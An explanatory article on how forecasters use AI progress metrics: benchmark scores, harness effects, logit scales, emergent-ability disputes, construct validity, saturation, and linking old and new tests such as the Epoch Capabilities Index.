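# Metrics of AI progress and what they can tell forecasters

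## What does a forecaster need from a measure of AI progress?

Metrics of AI progress are quantities that people measure repeatedly, by a stated procedure, to track how AI is changing. Many are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others track the computation used to train a model, the price of running it, or the revenue it earns for its developer. Several of the series that forecasters use come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on models and their hardware. Forecasters usually extend a series into the future and read off the date when it crosses some level. How well this works depends on which series they choose, and computer processors are a well-documented example.

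### Two trends in one industry

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second, and its transistor count is the number of tiny switches on the chip. The two rose together for decades because, as Gropp explains in *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, a smaller transistor also switches faster. People came to treat Moore's law as a law about speed, although it concerns the number of transistors per chip at constant cost.

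Clock speeds then stalled, though sources differ on when. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues found in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, that transistor counts had grown 16,000-fold in the 25 years after Intel released its 80386 chip, while clock frequencies had stagnated since 2000. Rieber dates the break to 2004 in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, and Gropp dates a practical ceiling of about 4 GHz to 2006. In the mid-2000s, a forecaster with only the clock-speed chart would have concluded that progress in computing was over, while one with only the transistor chart would have seen no change.

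Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) included a chart of clock speeds up to 2016. According to its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the points from 2001 onwards came from the 2002 update of the semiconductor industry's own roadmap. Actual speeds fell well short of them. The industry kept projecting speeds that were too high for some years. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, compared successive roadmaps and found that the 2006 numbers implied a 20 GHz clock by 2012, with growth of almost 18% a year. Later roadmaps cut the growth rate to about 8% and then to 4.3%, but real chips had stayed near 3 GHz since 2004.

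The roadmap predicted transistors correctly but not heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains why. When engineers shrank every dimension and voltage by a factor κ (typically 1.4), they could fit κ² as many switching elements on the same area, each element worked κ times as fast, and each switch took 1/κ³ of the energy. Those factors multiply to 1, so the heat per square millimetre stayed constant. In the early 2000s, voltages stopped falling in step with dimensions. With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor κ, so the product becomes κ² and the heat per square millimetre roughly doubles with every generation. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors for more processor cores.

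Someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted which of the two trends was more likely to last. *So far, the scaling trends are exponential*, a University of Washington course slide from the late 1990s, shows both chip complexity and clock frequency growing exponentially. It adds that the complexity trend might last until the end of scaling, but the frequency trend would not.

Computer buyers cared about performance per dollar rather than either number for its own sake. In Rieber's data, performance per dollar was still growing exponentially years after clock speeds had stalled. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years before its growth slowed sharply. Rupp, who added newer chips to a standard chart of processor trends, found that it was still rising slowly while core counts climbed.

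### From a metric to a date

Clock speed and transistor count are metrics. The target is what the forecaster wants to know about, in this case what computers will do for the money. A metric that stands in for a target nobody can measure directly is a proxy. Transistor counts doubled about every two years for more than half a century, but Our World in Data's *Moore’s Law* notes that speed and cost matter to someone using a computer, while the count itself does not.

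AI metrics are usually less directly related to what forecasters want to predict. For example, a forecaster might use yearly scores on a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks to predict the year in which accounting firms will leave most routine bookkeeping to AI. The forecaster would have to infer capability from the scores, then the real-world effect of that capability, and then when that effect will occur. Each inference rests on an assumption that can be wrong even if the others are right.

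The step from score to capability assumes that the test measures bookkeeping and not, say, familiarity with the test's format. Psychologists call this construct validity. It also assumes that the score rose because the model improved. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a score in roughly this form:

score = h(ability; protocol, budget, judge) + error

The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark. The protocol covers the prompts and the software around the model, the budget is the computation the model may use to answer, and the judge is the person or program that marks the answers. The same model scores higher with more attempts or a more lenient judge, even though its ability hasn't changed.

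Predicting AI's effects from its capabilities requires assuming that firms will use what works. They may adopt it late or not at all, because a regulator may insist on a human signature or half the clients may still keep paper receipts. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* argues that business and social factors shape the course of AI at least as much as technical ones. It gives the example of self-driving cars, which depended heavily on how far societies would tolerate experiments on public roads.

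The last step needs a threshold and a rate. If a metric M doubles every *d* months, then

months to the threshold = *d* × log₂(M at the threshold / M now)

Suppose the firms will switch when M reaches 16 times its present value, and M doubles every six months. They will then switch after four doublings, or two years. If the true threshold is 64 times the present value, they will switch after three years. The wait is also three years if the threshold is 16 times but M doubles every nine months. A fourfold error in the threshold therefore shifts the forecast by only a year, which is one reason forecasters like exponential trends. But the formula assumes that M keeps doubling at the same rate, and clock speed did not keep doubling.

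### Four kinds of metric

Common metrics of AI progress include inputs, test results, costs, and measures of use or outcomes. They move at different times, and a metric can lead or lag depending on whether the forecast is about the first system able to do a job or the widespread effects of such systems.

Measures of inputs, such as spending on data centres and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), can give forecasters early notice of AI progress. A company has to pay for a building and fill it with chips before it can train a model there, so outsiders can often see a large training run coming. But there is little public data connecting these inputs to what the resulting model can do. Costa audited the records of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task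 a model can complete. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems lacked a compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a time horizon. Costa picked the sample by hand, so these proportions may not hold for AI systems in general.

A developer can run a benchmark as soon as training ends, so test results arrive at about the same time as the capability and usually before its effects. They can also lag the capability, when an ability shows up only after someone builds better tools around the model. Agreement among tests is weaker evidence than it looks. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to something like three data points. Developers who optimise for a test can also weaken its link to ability, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

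Costs fall after a capability is first demonstrated and tend to fall before it is widely used. Firms have no reason to buy a system that does the books for more than an accountant charges until its price comes down. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to technical progress. Rieber found that the cost of a gigabyte of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed some of the factories in October 2011 and prices rose. Companies that had set their own prices expecting storage to keep getting cheaper struggled to keep their promises.

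Measures of use and outcomes, such as revenue, the share of firms using AI in their operations, or hours saved, lag capability, sometimes by years. They are the most direct measures for a forecaster who wants to predict AI's effects, though Costa points out that results in the field are hard to trace to any one model. Revenue lags the models that generated it, but it also helps pay for the computing power behind the next ones, so it is partly a leading indicator.

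### What a scale permits a forecaster to claim

A number can show that one thing ranks above another without showing by how much. In a 1946 article in *Science*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out four levels of measurement for things that social scientists cannot simply count, according to Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*. The nominal level only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts, but the other three matter for forecasts.

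An ordinal scale gives only an order. The standard example is mineral hardness, where one mineral ranks above another if it can scratch it, but the ranks don't show how much harder it is. A forecaster can use such a scale to say that one AI system is better than another, but not by how much. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces Stevens's table, which also classes raw scores as ordinal.

An interval scale has equal steps, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as big a change as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Saying that one value is twice another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Length, counts of objects, and temperature in kelvins are all measured on ratio scales. The textbook *Introductory Statistics* explains that a person who scores 30 has twice as much of the measured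 attribute as a person who scores 15 only if the scale has a true zero.

Benchmark scores are hard to interpret because their scale depends on whether they are used to count solved tasks or to measure ability. A model that solves 80 out of 100 tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 40, but this doesn't show that it is twice as able. The claim that ability is improving faster than before compares the sizes of improvements, so it needs at least an interval scale. The claim that ability doubles every year needs a ratio scale.

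Some statisticians reject the scheme as a guide to choosing statistical methods. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its users have never dealt with the classical criticisms and ignore decades of work in data analysis. For forecasting, the scheme seems more useful for checking wording than for ruling out particular calculations.

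### Bounded scores and the logistic curve

A percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, so equal steps in ability cannot keep producing equal steps in the score. Modellers often describe the relation with the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here the score is a fraction between 0 and 1, e is about 2.718, and x is the gap between the model's ability and the difficulty of the tasks. When the two are equal, x is 0 and the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that x rises by exactly 1 each year:

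| Year | x | Score | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |

Ability improves at a constant rate throughout. Anyone looking only at the scores would see progress speed up and then slow down. Solving the equation for x removes the bend:

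x = ln(score / (1 − score))

This inverse is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, and a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, although it is only one percentage point.

The logit recovers an interval scale for ability only if the logistic curve is the right one, and a score can have limits without that being true. Costa notes that the probit, which uses the normal distribution instead, is just as natural a choice. The logit also magnifies small errors near the ends of the score range. On a test of 100 questions, one wrong entry in the answer key can account for that whole step of 0.70, and a perfect score has no finite logit.

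### Four properties of a useful task attribute

To predict when AI will be able to do a kind of work it cannot yet do, a forecaster needs an attribute of tasks that correlates with how hard they are for AI. The best-known candidate is the time a skilled person takes to complete the task. A useful attribute must be measurable and interpretable, follow a stable trend, and be sufficient to explain difficulty.

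A forecaster needs a measure that can be applied to a task before any AI can do it. Human completion time meets this requirement. For example, we can already time an accountant closing a month's books. A difficulty rating based on which AI systems pass and fail would be a better guide, but nobody can compute one for a task that every system still fails. Timing people gets harder as tasks lengthen, because few programmers will now spend weeks on a project without AI help.

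A measure is interpretable if people can place work on its scale without laboratory tests. Most office workers can say which of their tasks take three hours, but they could not say which tasks match a description made up of eight separate numbers.

Stability means that the level of the attribute AI systems can handle rises at a steady rate. For human completion time, that level has risen fairly steadily across several orders of magnitude. But clock speed also rose steadily for decades before it levelled off, so a steady trend isn't guaranteed to continue unless we can explain what drives it.

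Sufficiency is the hardest to satisfy. It requires that

difficulty = f(attribute) + ε

with a small remainder ε. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark shows how an attribute can fall short. It consists of real freelance programming jobs, each with the sum the client paid, and one might expect the expensive jobs to be the hard ones. In fact price had little correlation with difficulty for AI. Human time probably falls short as well, if less badly. A tidy two-hour programming puzzle and two hours of working out what a vague client wants take equally long, and if AI systems do better on the puzzle, a test made up mostly of puzzles will overstate what they can do at work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better proxy for intrinsic difficulty than the time one person needs alone,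 since teams can split up many long projects. Forecasters can also record several attributes for each task and fit them together. That should explain more of the difficulty, at some cost in interpretability, because nobody has an intuition for where a job falls on a weighted sum.

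## What can a benchmark score and its curve over time show?

A benchmark score depends on the model and on choices that charts rarely show. Whoever runs the test picks a version of the task set, a judge, and a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and budget the model works with.

### How a score comes about

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each, is among the simplest benchmarks, but four programs for running it each prompt the model in different words, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. When Epoch AI varied the wording and settings for one model, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That difference isn't statistically significant, because a score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points even when the set-up stays the same.

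The set-up matters more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools instead of giving one answer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Developers can also leave out tasks without much notice. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, ran only 477 of the 500 problems for two of its models because of technical trouble. Scores for open-weight models also depend heavily on which company hosts the model, since some hosts cut answers short or return errors that count as failures.

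Even the computer's memory can affect the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same model, with the same harness and tasks, scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes and had no clear effect on the score. Beyond that, the model could install large software packages and run heavy programs, so it solved tasks it would otherwise have failed. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads under 3 percentage points unless the set-ups match.

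Published scores can still be reliable. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its independent runs, and most agreed closely. But GPQA needs no tools, so the same may not be true of tests of agents.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The foundation behind it ran Astra with two harnesses and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

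| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). A larger reasoning budget mostly helped on the Standard harness but made almost no difference on the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run was also cheaper than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

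OpenAI had already argued for such features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

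OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings that its customers use. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it wants to test every developer's model the same way, and because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself, so both numbers look sound. They are useful for different forecasts. Forecasters need to compare developers on the same harness to tell whether one has overtaken another. To predict what AI will be able to do next year, they should care more about results from the best harness available, since customers will probably use something like it.

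Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, announced a score of 99.9%. Many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, called Standard. The technology news site TNW made the same comparison, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

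A better harness can also raise the best score without a new model. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). NVIDIA claims to have reached 100% with the same model inside its own agent system, but it used the public games, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A chart of best scores over time therefore reflects improvements in both models and harnesses, which may happen at different rates.

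### Steady growth on two tests

Even with one harness throughout, steady progress produces a bent score curve, and the bend depends on the test's difficulty. Suppose that capability C rises by a steady 7.5 points each half-year, from 135 to 165, and that scores on test A follow a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (C − 150)))

Here 150 is the test's difficulty, the capability at which a model solves half the tasks. The slope, 0.2, sets how sharply the score rises with capability. Test B has the same slope but a difficulty of 165.

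| Half-years elapsed | Capability | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 142.5 | 18% | 1% |
| 2 | 150 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 157.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 4 | 165 | 95% | 50% |

On test A, progress again seems to speed up and then slow down, while on test B it seems to keep speeding up. In the final half-year, the gain on A fell from 32 points to 13 and the gain on B rose from 13 to 32, even though capability grew by 7.5 points, as it had in every earlier half-year.

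Straight-line forecasts of the score do badly here. A line through the first two results on test A predicts 31% for the third, but the actual score is 50%. A line through the third and fourth results predicts 114% for the fifth.

The slope also matters. If it were 0.4, test A would go from 5% to 95% within a year, which could easily be mistaken for a breakthrough. Slopes tend to be steep when all the tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can solve most of the rest.

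Converting the scores to logits straightens the curve, but it doesn't show how fast capability is growing. On test A, the logit rises by 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 each half-year. If capability grew twice as fast and the slope were half as steep, the scores could be the same. One test's history determines only the product of the growth rate and the slope. That is enough to predict when scores on that test will reach 90%, if growth stays steady, but not to tell how much more capable the models have become.

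### Does capability have a scale?

Some critics go further and argue that no available measure puts AI capability on an interval scale, where equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability. Scores are only loosely related to the ability people care about. They usually rank models in roughly the right order, but the gaps between scores are proportional to the gaps in ability only if the relationship is linear, and there's usually no way to check that.

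A test designer's choice of tasks also affects the gaps between scores. If 30 of a test's 100 tasks require reading a chart, a model that learns to read charts might gain 30 points at once. With only five such tasks, the same improvement would add 5 points. The mix of tasks can also affect which of two models ranks higher, if one is better at geometry and the other at algebra.

Whether successive gains on ARC-AGI-3 appear to grow or shrink depends on the scale used. On ARC Prize's own harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.16% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. The gains from each model to the next grow when measured in percentage points (7.4, 22.4 and 32.5) but shrink when measured in logits (3.0, 1.6 and 1.4). The models rank the same on both scales, and we can't tell from the scores which scale gives the right distances between them.

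The most practical response is to use metrics with natural units, such as hours, dollars or errors per thousand invoices. For example, ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes, and found that Astra with the Provider Adapter used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. This ratio is meaningful because the count has a true zero, but it doesn't show that Astra is twice as intelligent as a person. Natural units help most when the forecaster wants to predict the quantity being measured. A forecaster asking when AI will process an invoice for less than ten cents can use cost per invoice directly, without converting it into "capability".

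Head-to-head contests also provide a meaningful scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, a player of strength *a* beats a player of strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), so doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. This works for chess because being good at chess more or less means winning games. Most work has no opponent, and a model's odds of beating another on a coding test don't show how much more useful it is to an employer.

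A more hopeful reply is that AI researchers might arrive at a proper scale, as scientists did for temperature. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and scientists solved this by improving both the instruments and the theory. However, AI researchers don't yet have anything like the freezing and boiling points of water to calibrate against.

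The critics seem right that a benchmark curve alone can't establish that capability is accelerating. Their argument is a weaker objection to forecasts of when a score will cross a threshold, because stretching or squeezing the axis moves the threshold along with the scores and leaves the crossing date unchanged. The forecaster still has to choose an axis on which to extend the trend, but can check that choice against later results.

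### The dispute over emergent abilities

A test's scoring method can also make smooth progress look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until models reached a critical scale, then rose well above it. They called these abilities emergent. Their examples included modular arithmetic, where performance rose sharply at around 10²² operations of training compute, and they listed 137 such abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025). If abilities really appear this way, a forecaster can't predict them by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

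Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose that a task has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting all ten right |
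|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% |

The middle column rises evenly, while the last column stays near zero for a long time, then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar switch with arithmetic problems for OpenAI's GPT-3. They counted how many pieces of text would have to change to make each answer correct, instead of marking whole answers right or wrong. Most of the curves they redrew with such metrics were smooth, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

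Later work found that this explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' accuracy on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, over the course of training. Because accuracy is all-or-nothing on each question, it also tracked two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three measures began to improve only once the model's training loss, its error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level.

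A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities after the change of metric. It also questions Schaeffer and colleagues' cut-off for counting a jump as emergent, which required the gap between the best and worst scores to be at least 100 times the median gap between successive models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

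*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, change suddenly at the same point in training. Those models were small, and a jump during one training run doesn't necessarily mean a jump between model generations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported transitions, and that researchers still don't know which of the others reflect real changes inside the model.

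So a score stuck near zero is weak evidence that a model isn't improving. Partial credit can reveal progress earlier, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists across different metrics, prompts and subsets of tasks. But all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A company that needs every digit of a bank transfer to be correct can't use a model that gets nine out of ten digits right, so the jump reflects a real change in how useful the model is to that company.

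### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

All of this assumes that a test of reasoning measures reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how carefully benchmark designers had addressed that assumption. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and an AI model, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models.

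Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump.

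Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. The review also has limitations. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The articles end in 2024, before many of the agent benchmarks that forecasters now follow. A benchmark can also be valid even if its designers never wrote down why.

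Scores themselves provide a more direct check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability is a construct, something that can't be measured directly the way height can. Scores on two tests of the same construct should therefore agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

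In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether this holds. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four whose results depended too much on answer formatting, leaving 48.

Capability benchmarks agreed with each other, but those with different labels often agreed as much as those with the same label. Reasoning and knowledge tests, for example, ranked the models in much the same order. A single ability score also predicted withheld individual answers about as well as separate scores for reasoning and knowledge did. By contrast, safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed weakly or not at all.

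In a joint analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a score format predicted how well two benchmarks agreed more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept did (0.138). One popular bias test, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning when researchers score it by accuracy. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

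Desai and colleagues point out that a single general ability may drive scores on many tests, and that their method doesn't correct for this. Reasoning and knowledge could be distinct and still rise together because larger, better-trained models have more of both. Weak agreement among safety tests may also mean that "bias" covers several different things. Every task in the study was a single exchange, so the results may not apply to agents. The results did hold for models released both before and after October 2024. They suggest that forecasters shouldn't count reasoning and knowledge curves that rise together as two separate pieces of evidence.

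## How can models be compared once old tests are solved and replaced?

A benchmark can only distinguish between models whose scores lie between its floor and its ceiling. It is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that the differences between them are no larger than noise. Developers then move to a harder test, which leaves forecasters with two short series of scores instead of one long one. To keep following the trend, forecasters must put both tests on the same scale.

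### How many tests are saturated

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-only benchmarks and classed 29 as highly or very highly saturated. They compared the gap between the best score and the fifth-best with the statistical error to be expected in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

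saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable, and anything from 0.7 upwards counts as high.

The index depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 91%. By the usual formula, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points and the index is 0.007, so the test isn't saturated. But Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating their results. The 400 questions then count as 20, the standard error rises to 8 points, and the index becomes 0.78, which is high.

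When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (correlation 0.92). The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the claim that about half of the tests are saturated. The index also ignores how high the scores are. If the top five models all scored about 30%, the index would be high even though most of the tasks remained unsolved. They call this stagnation, and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

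Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but the trend wasn't statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

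### FrontierMath's changing problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). However, the original set had 50 problems, and Astra was tested on 43.

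Epoch AI changed the test because many of the problems contained mistakes. In January 2026 it found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It regraded old answers to one; it corrected the other and retested every model that had scored over 10% on the tier on that problem. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers. It released the second version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones.

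The corrections can't explain most of the rise. About 30 of the original problems remain unchanged in the test. The best model at launch solved two or three problems out of 50, so it solved at most about 10% of those 30. Astra missed about one problem in the whole corrected set, so it must have solved nearly all of those 30.

Errors in a test can also make progress seem to stop. If the original answer key had rejected the right answer to all 19 of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, a perfect model would have scored 62%. A forecaster might have mistaken the resulting plateau for a limit of the models. Scores rose across the board after the audit, while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts.

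Composite scores change in the same way. Artificial Analysis, which runs a public leaderboard, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and moved it to version 4.3 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version with 53, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. Forecasters can't simply add that 53 to a chart of scores from older versions, because the same model can score differently on each version.

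### Linking an old test to a new one

Linking means placing two tests on a common scale, usually using models tested on both. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 50% on a new one, or 2.2 and 0 in logits. If the two tests have the same slope, the new test is 2.2 logits harder for every model.

A later model scores 80% on the new test, or 1.4 logits. Nobody has run it on the old test, but the link predicts a score of 1.4 + 2.2 = 3.6 logits there, or about 97%.

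Results from a single shared model aren't enough to tell whether the slopes are equal. If the new test is twice as steep as the old one, the later model should score about 95% on the old test, and if it is half as steep, about 99%. These scores are close but imply very different amounts of progress. In logits on the old test, the later model is 0.7 ahead of the earlier one in the first case and 2.8 ahead in the second.

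A second model scored on both tests helps show whether their slopes are equal. If they are, a weaker model that scored 60% on the old test should score about 14% on the new one. A score of 3% would suggest that the new test is about twice as steep. But real scores are noisy, so linking the tests precisely requires many shared models.

In a single-author preprint, Costa tested how well two links work in practice. The first was between two versions of the task suite that METR uses to measure time horizons. Seven AI systems had results on both, and the slope between them on a logarithmic scale was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, rather than the doubling that a slope of 1 would give, and a 16-fold difference between two models becomes a 28-fold difference. Forecasters who added the new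 results to the old series would mistake some of this difference in scale for faster progress.

The estimate is rough. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, and Costa's method assumes the old measurements have no error. With so few systems, the slope must differ from 1 by about 25% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference as reliably would take 31 shared systems.

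Costa's other link joined MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems tested on both. The slope was 0.976 in logits, 1.043 in probits, 1.312 in percentage points and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. The new test therefore looks like a uniformly harder version of the old one only on the first two scales, where the slope is close to 1. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, more answer options and more emphasis on reasoning, so even a slope of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that both tests measure the same ability.

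### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links dozens of tests at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind, where two of them worked. It uses the same logistic curve as before:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The search doesn't use release dates or training compute, so newer models don't automatically get a higher C.

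The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each C, D and α instead of a single best one. Epoch AI publishes the average for each model with a 90% credible interval. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes less noise in scores near 0% or 100%.

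In the original study, the 1,324 scores covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability from the scores available, without estimating the missing ones, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range reveal little, because a model that gets everything right might be slightly or vastly more capable than the test requires. If developers tend to publish only their better results, their models will look more capable than they are, and the formula can't correct for that.

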